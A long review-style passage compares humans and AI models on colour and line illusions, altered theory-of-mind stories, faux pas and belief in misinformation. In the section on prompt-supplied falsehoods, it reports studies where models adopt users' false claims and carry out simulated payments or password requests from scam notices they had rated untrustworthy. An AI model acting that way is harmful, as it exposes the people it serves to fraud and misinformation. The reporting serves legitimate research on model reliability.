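When an illusion is new, a model's answer is less likely to come from recognising it. For *Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes*, Mao, Tang and Suhr (2024) generated 19,000 realistic images, half of them with a colour illusion. In one, two identical patches of wall behind a baseball player look different because of what surrounds them. The researchers recruited 241 people, showed each image to five of them, and kept as illusions only the images that fooled most of the five.

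Mao and colleagues first trained several open models to compare colours in ordinary images. The models then got more than 75% of the control images right but did much worse on the illusions. Some wrong answers matched people's, while others matched neither human perception nor the actual colours. In two families of models with the same general design, larger models gave more human-like answers. Like people, LLaVA-1.5, the one model the researchers examined in detail, made more mistakes when the patches were side by side than when one was above the other.

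Unlike the Claude models in Watanabe's experiment, these models gave similar answers whether they were asked about human perception or actual pixel values. They may not have learned the distinction, or the illusions may have affected their visual processing.

Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, looked for the source of an error inside a model. They used a little-known figure with a short sloping line on the left and a column of 11 dots on the right. If extended, the line would hit the top dot, but most people choose a lower one. None of the four models tested could name the figure, although three could usually name classic illusions.

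The 131 human participants were off by 4.15 dots on average, and only six chose the top dot when counting from the top. The five models that answered the same questions were off by between 4.9 and 7.8 dots. It is hard to tell whether these similar errors reflect a shared illusion, because the line points to the top dot and so every error is downward. A model that picked dots at random or always chose the middle dot would be off by five on average, and three of the five models had averages between 4.9 and 5.2. Watanabe and colleagues recommend that future experiments place the correct dot in the middle.

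They then examined one of these models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. A simple statistical method applied to the vision encoder's output recovered the line's angle to within about two degrees and the correct dot to within one position, on average. The encoder had therefore kept the information needed for the right answer. The researchers also estimated which digit ranked highest at each layer of the language model. The correct answer, 1, ranked highest in layers 35 to 45 of 64, but 5 ranked above it in the later layers.

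Watanabe and colleagues suggest that the model learned this bias from people's descriptions and labels of other images. If so, the error would be inherited, even though the model did not know the figure. But the analysis used only one image, and its correct answer was 1, so the early lead of 1 could reflect a general preference for that digit. The error appears in the language model, but text may not have caused it, since the model may be bad at using the encoder's information about angles.

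Giving the model the correct answer moved its average choice from 5.45 to 1.35, while naming the illusion or asking it to ignore prior knowledge changed little. The Claude models, however, still gave the illusion answers when told the true measurements. The results may differ because the questions were different. Watanabe and colleagues asked which dot the line would hit, so a model that accepted the stated answer only had to repeat it. The Claude models had to say how the figure looked, which can't be determined from the true measurements.

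Ambiguous figures are further evidence that models respond to the details of unfamiliar images. In *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave five models from the LLaVA family the duck-rabbit drawing and 50 newly generated images of the same kind. Rotating the image switched the models' answer between duck and rabbit for 37 to 44 of the new images, depending on the model. On the original drawing, a red circle near the duck's beak made "duck" more likely, and adding "It's Easter" to the question made "rabbit" more likely. The models usually named only one animal, as people tend to see only one at a time.

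Takatsuki and colleagues compared these results with published findings on people rather than testing participants themselves. Neither answer to the duck-rabbit is wrong, so people and models are similar in how they handle ambiguity, not in a shared error.

### Networks that never learned from text

Vision-language models all learn from human descriptions, so testing whether an illusion depends on those descriptions requires networks trained only on images. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions* (2018), Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues found that networks trained to remove noise or blur from photographs, or to correct for the colour of the lighting, reproduced human responses to visual illusions.

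In a follow-up, *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2019) trained two network designs on the same photographs, one with two hidden layers and one with four, with more units in each. They trained each design to remove noise, to remove blur, and to do both. These networks output an image, so the researchers could check whether two identical grey patches came out with different brightness. To clean up one part of a picture, a network has to use the parts around it, so those parts can change the result.

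Each network was tested on five brightness illusions. Across the three tasks, the two-layer networks shifted brightness in the same direction as people do in 14 of 15 cases, and the four-layer networks in 12 of 15. The networks were trained to match the original photographs closely, without any human judgements of brightness, so they could not have inherited the illusions. Gomez-Villa and colleagues argue that such illusions arise in any system that has to perform basic visual tasks in natural surroundings.

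Results also varied between networks. A separate 17-layer noise-removal network reproduced only two of the five illusions, and only weakly. Its depth may not be the only reason, because its makers had trained it independently. Even the networks that reproduced an illusion's direction did not necessarily match its strength. When the researchers simulated an experiment in which people adjust one colour until it looks the same as another, the networks' matches differed from human ones. Networks of this general kind also make errors that people don't, such as misclassifying adversarial images, which contain changes too small for people to notice.

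Training on human judgements can produce illusions as well. The survey *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained image networks to match people's responses to illusions. The networks came close to the human responses, and some showed stronger illusions than people. They inherited these errors because they were trained to reproduce them, but the survey also cites illusion-like responses in networks trained only to recognise objects in photographs.

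Motion illusions appear less reliably in networks that learn only from video. In 2018, Eiji Watanabe and colleagues reported that PredNet, a network that learns to predict the next frame of a video, reproduced the rotating snakes illusion. They had trained it on footage from cameras that people wore on their caps at Disney World. Given the same still picture of the snakes 20 times, it predicted that the rings would turn in the direction people see them turn.

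Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023), in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, confirmed this result with a trained network from Watanabe's group. They also trained ten new networks with the same design on the same videos, changing only the random starting values. These networks varied widely in whether they predicted the rotation. None predicted it for a greyscale version of the snakes, which people also see as rotating, and training on greyscale videos did not help. The same design and data can therefore produce a network with or without the illusion, so researchers who change the design or the data need several training runs before they can attribute a difference to that change.

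## Why do models fail altered false-belief stories?

Before making the look-alike illusions, Ullman ran a similar experiment with stories. Small changes to a classic psychology test made the usual answers wrong, but the language model GPT-3.5 kept giving them.

The false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983, tests whether children can separate what someone believes from what is true. In a common version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne moves the marble to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look when she returns. Sally didn't see the move, so the right answer is the basket. Another version uses misleading packaging, such as a crayon box full of sweets, and the child has to say what someone who hasn't looked inside will expect to find. Children begin to pass such tests at around four. Psychologists usually take passing as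 a sign of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people think, want and feel.

Language models soon did well on these tests too. *Do Large Language Models Know What Humans Know?* (2022) gave a written version to people and to GPT-3, and found that both were sensitive to the characters' beliefs. Michal Kosinski then tested a range of models on 40 new tasks, written by a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis. According to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-old children do. Kosinski argued that either the models had developed a theory of mind or the tests did not measure it.

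### A transparent bag of popcorn

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) begins with one of Kosinski's stories that GPT-3.5 had passed. A bag contains popcorn but is labeled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag and can't see what is inside, and she reads the label. The model gave "chocolate" a 99% probability of being the next word after "She believes that the bag is full of". When Sam opened the bag and looked inside, the model gave "popcorn" 100%. It seemed to distinguish the bag's contents from Sam's belief about them.

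Ullman then made the bag transparent, added that its contents were visible, and removed the statement that Sam couldn't see inside. Sam can now see the popcorn, so she has no reason to trust the label. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% and "popcorn" 0%.

The result depended on the question, however. When the same story ended with "She loves eating", the model gave "popcorn" a probability of 58% and "chocolate" 36%. Ullman had at first reported an error here too, but traced it to an accidental double space in the prompt. That space alone made "chocolate" the more likely word, so modest differences between these probabilities mean little.

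Seven other changes also produced errors. Some were made to a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. For the original story, GPT-3.5 gave a 98% probability to the correct answer, that John thinks the cat is still in the basket. The table shows the probability it gave to the wrong belief after each change.

| Story | Change | Wrong belief (%) |
|---|---|---|
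| Bag | The bag is transparent | 95 |
| | Sam cannot read | 98 |
| | A friend whom Sam believes has told her about the popcorn | 97 |
| | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87 |
| Cat | The containers are transparent | 94 |
| | The cat sits on the containers, not in them | 97 |
| | Mark phones John to tell him about the move, and John believes him | 97 |
| | The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99 |

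Ullman concludes that models like GPT-3.5 probably had no theory of mind (ToM). The model may have seen so many stories like the one about Sally and Anne that it learned a script, in which the character looks where the object no longer is. The last row fits this explanation well, because Mark put the cat in the box himself. On this view, the model follows the script instead of understanding minds as people do. The argument assumes that the changes "shouldn't matter to an entity that has ToM", but Ullman did not test people.

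### The alterations that people fail

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) checked this assumption in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. They applied the four changes to the cat story and to similar stories about a carton of juice and some chocolate biscuits, making 15 stories including the unaltered versions. Each of 757 people read one story, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA2-70B each responded to every story 15 times in separate chats.

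People failed on two of the four changes to the false-belief stories. The supplement to *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* gives the results for each change.

| Change | When the character could learn the new location | People | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent containers | After returning | Failed | Failed |
| "On" instead of "in" | After returning | Failed | Failed |
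| The mover tells the character | Before returning | Passed | Failed |
| Question about the mover | Before returning | Passed | Not listed as a failure |

LLaMA2-70B did about as badly as the GPT models, although it consistently passed the question about the mover. The clearest model failure that people did not share was therefore the one about testimony. In the juice story, Mia texts Lucy that she will move the juice to the fridge, and Lucy believes her. People understood that Lucy would then look in the fridge.

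With transparent containers, people tended to answer that the character would look where they had left the object. This answer has some justification, because the question asked where John would look for the cat "when John comes back home", which could mean where he would head first, before noticing the cat through the plastic. The story also ends by stating that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which people may have taken as a hint that he was still mistaken. Models could have read the story in the same way, but that wouldn't explain their failure on the testimony versions, where John or Lucy knew about the move in advance.

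One reviewer quoted in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* (2024) was not persuaded by the human results. The reviewer thought the models did much worse than people and asked of the human errors, "Is it in the same way as the machines?" Strachan and colleagues agreed that the question mattered. Their paper does not settle whether people and models stuck to a familiar script or failed to consider that one can see through glass.

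They also argued that the altered stories require knowledge of materials and space, so a model might fail them for reasons unrelated to understanding minds. The reviewer replied that the original task requires such knowledge too. To know that Sally is mistaken, a child has to realise that she can't see the marble from outside the room. The objection is fair because both versions require physical reasoning, but the changes may still make that reasoning harder.

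The reviewer also tried a new story on GPT-4. Anna puts concert tickets in the side pocket of her purse and leaves it with Beth, who thinks about taking them out but doesn't. Beth moves them to the front pocket only after Anna returns. GPT-4 answered that Anna would check the side pocket, where she had put them. The reviewer suspected that psychologists who had read many Sally-Anne stories might make the same mistake if they skimmed the text.

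Experts and models could share an error because both know the standard story too well. In that case, the model would not have inherited the error, because the answer it learned is correct for the standard story. Everyday experience could have a similar effect on people who have never heard of the test, because people generally look for things where they left them, and writers describe characters who do the same. Both explanations are conjectures, since none of these experiments retrained a model without such stories.

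### The inference that GPT-4 did not make

Models may also fail these stories for reasons other than following a script. To answer correctly about a transparent container, a model has to connect several facts: people can see inside the container, the character looks at it, and she recognises what she sees. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) tested which connection was missing by stating them one at a time. SCALPEL is the paper's name for this method of making small changes to a failed item.

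In one of the 14 stories, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam". She is delighted, and the model has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Each model answered each story 20 times, and the table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Addition to the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 20 |
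| Anyone can see inside the container | 19 | 20 |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37 | 40 |
| She then looks and recognises what is inside | 54 | 90 |
| She then looks and recognises what the label says | – | 27 |
| She then looks and visualises what is inside | – | 56 |

Explaining that people could see inside made no difference, so the word "transparent" probably wasn't the problem. Mentioning that Anna looked at the container helped, but both models still chose the label more than half the time. GPT-4 improved greatly only when Anna also recognised the contents.

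The last two rows show controls for two other ways the added sentence might have helped: by making the story longer, with more words between the label and the question, or by drawing attention to Anna's mind. A sentence of about the same length, in which Anna recognises the label, raised GPT-4's score by only seven points. Having her visualise the contents also helped much less than having her recognise them. Pi and colleagues ran these controls only on GPT-4 because the version of GPT-3.5 they had used was no longer available.

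The researchers conclude that GPT-4 often failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container recognises what is in it. When a sentence stating this was added to the story, GPT-4 used it to work out what Anna liked. It could not have been relying on a memorised script alone, because the added sentence does not make the story any more like the standard one.

But the added sentence supplies much of the answer. GPT-4 no longer had to work out what someone knows from what they can see, which is a large part of theory of mind. Pi and colleagues accept this and argue that a system with a robust theory of mind should make the inference unaided. GPT-3.5 barely rose above chance even with the added sentence, so it was probably failing at other steps too.

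It is still unclear whether people share this failure. Pi and colleagues cite Strachan and colleagues as evidence that people also do poorly on transparent containers with misleading labels. However, Strachan and colleagues' altered stories were all about moved objects, and none involved a label. People might do much better with the popcorn bag, because Sam is looking straight at it when she forms her belief.

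### Knowing the likelier answer but not choosing it

Strachan and colleagues found a different kind of failure when they tested understanding of faux pas, remarks that offend someone by accident. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains in her new house. Her friend Lisa comes round, calls the curtains horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no.

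GPT-4 scored well below people on these stories, although it matched or beat them on tests of false beliefs, irony, hints and misleading statements. It recognised that Jill would feel hurt, but usually answered that the story did not make clear whether Lisa knew. Of 349 responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, only two stated that the speaker knew.

Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. The models might fail to infer what the speaker knew, think of several possibilities without being able to rank them, or identify the most likely possibility but avoid committing to it. To separate these explanations, the researchers instead asked whether it was more likely that the speaker, Lisa, knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then answered every question correctly, which supports the third explanation.

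A model that always answered that the speaker didn't know would also get a perfect score, because the speaker in a faux pas story never knows. The researchers therefore wrote six new stories with three endings each and tested 900 more people. In one story, Amanda meets Michael, an awkward boy from her old English class who has since become confident. She either insults the awkward boy from her class, which suggests that she hasn't recognised Michael, asks where the bar is, or asks whether Michael still writes poetry, which suggests that she has recognised him.

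GPT-4's answers changed with the remark, as people's did. When the remark gave no clue about what the speaker knew, GPT-4 said it was unsure 47% of the time, compared with 9% for people. LLaMA2-70B had outscored both people and GPT-4 on the original faux pas test, but its answers did not differ significantly between the remark that gave no clue and the one that implied the speaker knew. It probably scored high because it tended to assume the speaker didn't know, so GPT-4 had understood the stories better despite its lower score.

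GPT-4's caution may not be a mistake. Another of the journal's reviewers admitted to being similarly cautious about a story in which an uncle insults an apple pie, and only 78% of people had given the expected answer to that story. The researchers replaced it in the paper with the curtains story, for which 92% of people had given the expected answer.

Strachan and colleagues attribute the caution to OpenAI's efforts to stop its models from making things up. They call this a possible effect of the model's architecture, but such efforts include training, so they are at least partly post-training. The researchers did not test a version of GPT-4 without these measures, so the cause is unconfirmed. The sceptical reviewer objected that a cautious model should also refuse to interpret hints, yet GPT-4 interpreted them well. The researchers replied that a question about a hint allows speculation,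 whereas the faux pas question requires a firm answer about what someone knew.

### Outdated beliefs and outdated photographs

The altered stories show when models fail, but not how they pass the standard ones. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) examined the attention heads of two open models, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-27B, to find out whether the models used a mechanism specific to beliefs or a general one for tracking outdated information.

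The method relies on pairs of stories with the same answer. In one, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away before its owner moves it to Juniper Lane. In the other, the truck starts on Juniper Lane and Alice watches the owner move it to Elm Avenue. She would look for it on Elm Avenue in both stories, but her belief is out of date only in the first, where she misses the move.

The researchers swapped the outputs of single heads, as Studdiford and Lupyan did with reasoning problems. They ran the model on the story in which Alice watches, but replaced one head's output with its output from the story in which she doesn't. If the head carries the answer, nothing should change, because both answers are Elm Avenue. If it signals that a belief is out of date, the model's answer should shift toward Juniper Lane, the truck's original location.

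In Qwen, the heads with the largest effects were mostly in layers 29 to 35 of 48. A largely separate group in layers 36 to 46 retrieved the answer. The earlier heads seemed to direct the later ones to either the old or the new location. Altering the signal before it reached the later heads shifted their attention from one location to the other.

Sahin and colleagues then replaced the beliefs with photographs. A photograph of the truck taken before the move still shows it on Elm Avenue, but understanding this requires no knowledge of minds. They also used short Python programs, in which a copy of a list keeps its old values when the original changes, but a second name for the same list gives the new ones.

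Largely the same heads responded to beliefs, photographs and code. Their effects for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with their effects for photographs and at 0.90 with their effects for code. The researchers also measured how the outputs of 22 of these heads differed between outdated and up-to-date photographs, and added that difference while the model processed stories about beliefs. This moved the model's answers toward the other location by 23.2 points on its internal scale, slightly more than the 20.9 points produced by the equivalent difference from belief stories. The difference from code moved them by 15.6 points. Transfer in other directions was weaker. For example, the difference from belief stories had only 36% as much effect on code as the difference from code itself.

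These results make it less likely that the models rely on a memorised Sally-Anne script, because such a script would not help with photographs or Python. They don't rule out a more abstract template, since all the items had a similar structure. The models might also have belief-specific mechanisms that the experiment did not detect. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the shared heads develop in pretraining or later.

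The experiment used standard stories, so it only suggests a possible explanation for the failures on altered ones. When John returns to a room with a transparent box, the heads may still signal that his belief is out of date because the model hasn't inferred that he will see the cat. This would agree with the SCALPEL results, in which GPT-4 could use Anna's knowledge but did not infer that she had it. Repeating the swaps on altered stories would test this explanation.

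### What passing the test can show

Hu and colleagues argue that researchers disagree about theory of mind in models partly because some ask whether a model gives the same answers as people, while others ask whether it reaches them by the same computation. Success on standard tests supports the claim that models give the same answers. Researchers use failures on altered stories to challenge the claim that models use the same computation.

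Their example is a robot that takes the mirror test, in which an animal sees its reflection with a red dot on its forehead. If the animal touches its own forehead, researchers infer that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test could still be valid for animals.

Ullman similarly responds to Kosinski's dilemma by arguing that we can accept false-belief tests for children and still doubt a model that passes, because we also know something about how each of them learned. Children see far fewer examples than a language model does. A model may also have an easier way to get the right answer. Hu and colleagues point out that if Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model could predict that Anne will look in the kitchen simply because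 forks are usually there.

Sahin and colleagues' results suggest that models may process false beliefs differently from people. In people, the right temporoparietal junction, a brain region, responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs, which many neuroscientists take as evidence of a specialised mechanism for understanding minds. Sahin and colleagues found no such specialisation in the attention heads they studied. Whether a general mechanism counts as theory of mind depends on whether the term refers to an ability or to the human way of exercising it.

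### Newer models

The failures described so far come mostly from models released in 2023 or earlier. *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind* (Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues, 2026) tested ten kinds of alteration, five of them from Ullman. Accuracy dropped steeply in all six models tested, which were also older open models, such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mixtral. Asking the models to track the character's belief after each sentence improved accuracy overall but lowered it on some kinds of alteration.

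In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) found that reasoning models were consistently less sensitive to changes in the stories than models that answered directly. They tested models including GPT-5 and Claude, and wrote a new story for each of Ullman's principles because the originals may have been in the models' training data. They think reasoning models find the correct solution more reliably, and see less evidence of a new kind of reasoning about minds. They could not fully match the conditions for different models.

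As with the reasoning problems, models that score better can answer less like people. When a container is transparent, the expected answer is that the character sees the object inside, but most of Strachan and colleagues' participants apparently thought otherwise.

GPT-5 also avoids a mistake that adults make on an ordinary false-belief task. Adults who know where an object is overestimate the chance that a mistaken character will look there, an effect called the curse of knowledge. In an experiment published in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 gave almost 100% to the place that matched the character's belief and 0% to the true location, however much it reasoned. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not show this pattern. Strachan and colleagues suggested that people find false beliefs hard because they must set aside their own view, while a model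 may have no such view to suppress. That could explain GPT-5's result, but not why the older models differed.

A harder test requires models to create beliefs as well as track them. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) asked models and people to make a character believe something by moving objects and directing characters between rooms. When the goal was a false belief, GPT-5 succeeded about 25 percentage points more often than people. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 21 points behind people and Claude Opus 4.1 was 18 behind, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not differ significantly from them. According to a summary by the research company Prolific, people and all the models found it easier to create true beliefs than false ones. GPT-5 solved about 80% of the tasks, but its performance varied more than people's when the context changed.

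## Do people and models believe the same misinformation?

False-belief stories test whether a model can track someone else's mistaken belief. Researchers also test whether models accept false claims themselves, and usually call this susceptibility to misinformation. The term covers three things: repeating a falsehood learned in training, accepting one in the prompt, and predicting that a particular person would believe one.

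When asked about vaccines, a model might say that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals. It might also agree with this claim after reading a web page that makes it, or say that someone who distrusts science would probably believe it. That last answer could be correct, and the model could give it without accepting the claim.

### Falsehoods learned in training

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The paper distinguishes two reasons for a model's false answers. One is that the model has not learned a task well enough, as when GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123, which is really 152,643. The other is that the false answer is likely in the training text, so the training objective favours it. Lin and colleagues call this kind of answer an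 "imitative falsehood". For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

Frequency matters because each appearance of a sentence adds to the total that pretraining minimises. A superstition that appears on 1,000 pages therefore counts for far more than a correction that appears on ten. Larger models fit their training text more closely, so Lin and colleagues expected them to repeat more falsehoods, and the larger models did. In GPT-Neo/J, an open family similar to GPT-3, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. The best version of GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of the questions.

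The scoring may have favoured small models, because it counted answers like "No comment" as truthful and larger models gave more informative answers. But larger models also did worse when they had to choose between given answers. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than small ones, so the form of the questions was probably not the problem. These results support the explanation that models imitate false answers from their training text, although the researchers did not search that text for them.

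Some imitative falsehoods do not come from human errors. When asked for a reasonable defence against a suspected vampire, GPT-3 recommended inviting the suspect in and staking them. Writers of vampire stories don't believe this, so the model made the mistake of presenting fiction as fact.

TruthfulQA's human score of 94% came from one person, who answered 250 questions with internet access. The score shows that the questions are answerable, but not how many people hold each misconception. TruthfulQA therefore can't show whether the falsehoods models repeat most are also the ones people believe most.

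*Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, still listed TruthfulQA as an example of unwanted imitation. But among newer models, the most capable often score highest on TruthfulQA, and even pretrained models seem to improve with size. Assistants score well above pretrained models of similar general ability, which suggests that post-training has made models more truthful.

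Some of the improvement may come from the test itself. It has been public since 2021, so newer models may have trained on it. The style of its answers also gives clues about which are true. A simple classifier that uses six style features, and never sees the question, can tell true answers from false ones 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Falsehoods in the prompt

A model that knows the right answer may abandon it when the prompt argues for a wrong one. Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, examined how this changes with instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions. They used 1,464 multiple-choice questions, each with a paragraph supporting a wrong option, and calculated

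susceptibility = correct answers that change to the promoted wrong answer ÷ all answers that were correct without the paragraph.

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right on its own, then chooses the promoted answer on 40 of those 80. Its susceptibility is 50%, because the 20 questions it originally got wrong don't count.

The paragraph appeared in the same user message as the question, in a separate user message, or in a message attributed to the assistant, which is the model's own role. All of the six tuned models except Qwen2.5 7B accepted the falsehood more often from the user than from the assistant. All six accepted it more often in a separate user message than in the same message as the question. This second difference was 5 to 8 percentage points for most models and averaged 22 points for Mistral 7B.

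Han and colleagues also tested the pretrained versions of the four open models. Before instruction tuning, all four were most susceptible to falsehoods from the assistant. Tuning made three of them most susceptible to falsehoods from the user instead. In most of the tuned models, the difference in susceptibility to user and assistant falsehoods shrank when the falsehoods were longer.

Some of the change may come from the format, because pretrained models have no chat format and the researchers had to make up labels for the two speakers. Part of the susceptibility may also come from following instructions. At least one version of the prompt told the models to answer "based on the document", and a person given the same instructions might give the document's answer without believing it. Han and colleagues tested no people, so we don't know how people would respond to the same paragraphs.

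If tuning teaches a model to defer to users, the model can repeat false claims from their prompts that it did not inherit from its training text.

*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues on false medical information, in which models acted on premises they knew enough to reject. Its own experiment tested whether models act on claims they distrust. It used 196 false notices generated by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, each paired with a genuine one from the same fictional organisation. Of the false notices, 79 asked for passwords or payments and 117 concerned logistics, such as a new time or place. Each model rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. A user then asked it to do what the notice requested, using simulated tools for tasks such as making payments and updating calendars. The table shows how often the models did so, in percent.

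| Model | False notices | False notices rated 1–3 | False notices, no rating step | Genuine notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75 | 63 | 98 | 96 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83 | 73 | 91 | 99 |
| Qwen3 14B | 99 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72 | 67 | 97 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29 | 27 | 48 | 89 |

Models often acted on notices they had just rated as untrustworthy. Four of the five models were more careful when they had to give a rating first, so tests that ask for one may underestimate the problem. Gemini refused every false request for passwords or payments but acted on 48% of the false logistics notices, which it rated only 1.7 on average. The four open models acted on 65–99% of the real scam messages and false claims that they rated 3 or lower.

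The model's actions are better evidence of obedience than of belief, because the user's request influenced them more than the notice's credibility did. When users just forwarded a notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level, although actions on genuine notices fell by a similar proportion. Adding obvious signs of a scam lowered the average rating by almost a point but reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points.

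People might do the same in some of these situations. An office assistant whose manager asks them to move a meeting may comply despite some doubts, and many of the logistics notices contained no sign that they were false. Kanaan and colleagues did not give people these tasks, so we don't know whether people would have been more careful than the models.

Models may also be too ready to judge statements as true, a tendency called truth bias. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) cites earlier work that put truth bias at 67–99% in three models. In the paper's own study of 4,800 judgements by eight models, reasoning models showed less truth bias than the others, but still more than human benchmarks.

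### Seeing a statement again

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *CogBias* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that found an average effect of half a standard deviation, and work showing that the effect occurs even when people know the statement is false. The paper compares this effect to models' confidence in false statements that appear often in their training data. However, a person may need only one earlier exposure, while pretraining adjusts a model over many examples. Repeating a statement within a prompt is closer to the experiments on people.

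Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, ran a matched test of this kind with 1,000 people and 1,000 participants simulated by GPT-3. Each participant rated 32 statements for truth, interest, importance or cheerfulness, then rated a second set of 32, half of them repeated from the first. Repetition raised truth ratings by 0.26 points in people and 0.54 in GPT-3, for statements that would otherwise get a middling rating on the six-point scale. It had no reliable effect in either group on the other three ratings, or on truth ratings when the participant had already rated the same statement for truth.

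Although repetition affected people and GPT-3 in similar ways, they sometimes rated the same statement very differently. People gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average truth rating of 2.0, while GPT-3 gave it the maximum of 6.0. People rated the claim that the Ohio Penguins are a baseball team 3.7, compared with GPT-3's 1.6. These were the largest disagreements, and across all 100 statements the two sets of ratings were positively correlated.

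The effect of repetition varies in newer models. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) used the same 100 statements in a simulated social media feed. A model saw one statement in five successive batches of posts, then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. The table shows the estimated effect of repetition on each rating.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Cheerfulness |
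|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues consider Gemma the closest to people because repetition raised its truth ratings more than its other ratings. But Gemma also rated repeated statements as more important and more cheerful, which Griffin and colleagues' human participants did not. Repetition had no reliable effect on GPT-5-nano's truth ratings.

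Psychologists usually explain the human effect by saying that familiar statements are easier to process and that people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. It isn't clear that models have anything equivalent. The causal mask alone can't explain why Gemma, Qwen and Llama differ, because all three have one. Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that training decisions are responsible, but they did not compare different ways of training the same model. They also collected no new human ratings, so there is no matched human result for the social media version.

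### Predicting what a person would believe

In other studies, a model answers as a particular kind of person. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, had people and models rate the same 280 claims. GPT-4o wrote the 240 false claims, and the other 40 were true and about the same events. Each of 749 American adults rated 20 claims for believability. GPT-4o-mini rated all 280 in the role of 50 different people, using profiles from another survey.

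GPT-4o-mini, when given no advice about misinformation, rated true claims only 0.77 points higher than false ones on a seven-point scale. It rated a random true claim above a random false one about 68% of the time, compared with 76% for people. The claims concerned events that happened after the model's training data ended, but people could have heard about them. The gap between true and false claims was 1.27 points when the model reported some general knowledge of the topic, but only 0.28 when it reported no factual basis for judging. Lack of knowledge may explain much of its difficulty in telling true claims from false ones.

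These averages don't show whether people and the model believed the same false claims. They also can't show whether the model predicted any individual's beliefs, because the profiles did not describe the people who rated the claims. The results may not apply to misinformation written by people.

*Persuasion at Play* (Borah, Mihalcea and Pérez-Rosas, 2025) compared people's and models' judgements of individual rumours from Twitter and Reddit. The models played people who were rural or urban, male or female, and young or old. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, GPT-3.5 scored 0.41 with people from the same groups, Llama 3 70B scored 0.12 and Qwen2.5 72B scored 0.03. Only two people represented each group in the main experiment. They also read arguments written by GPT-3.5, while the models read arguments written by people, so the conditions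 were not fully matched.

Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, tested models' predictions about individuals. They used three surveys about false claims, with 1,571 participants in total: two American surveys on health and climate change, and a South Korean one on pandemic politics. They gave a range of models a profile of each participant, covering demographics, attitudes, habits and the people the participant talks to. The models then answered the same survey questions about whether the participant believed each claim and would share it.

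| | Health | Climate | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between belief and sharing, people | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Correlation between belief and sharing, models | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Variation in belief explained by profile, people (%) | 7 | 10 | 23 |
| Variation in belief explained by profile, models (%) | 83 | 76 | 74 |

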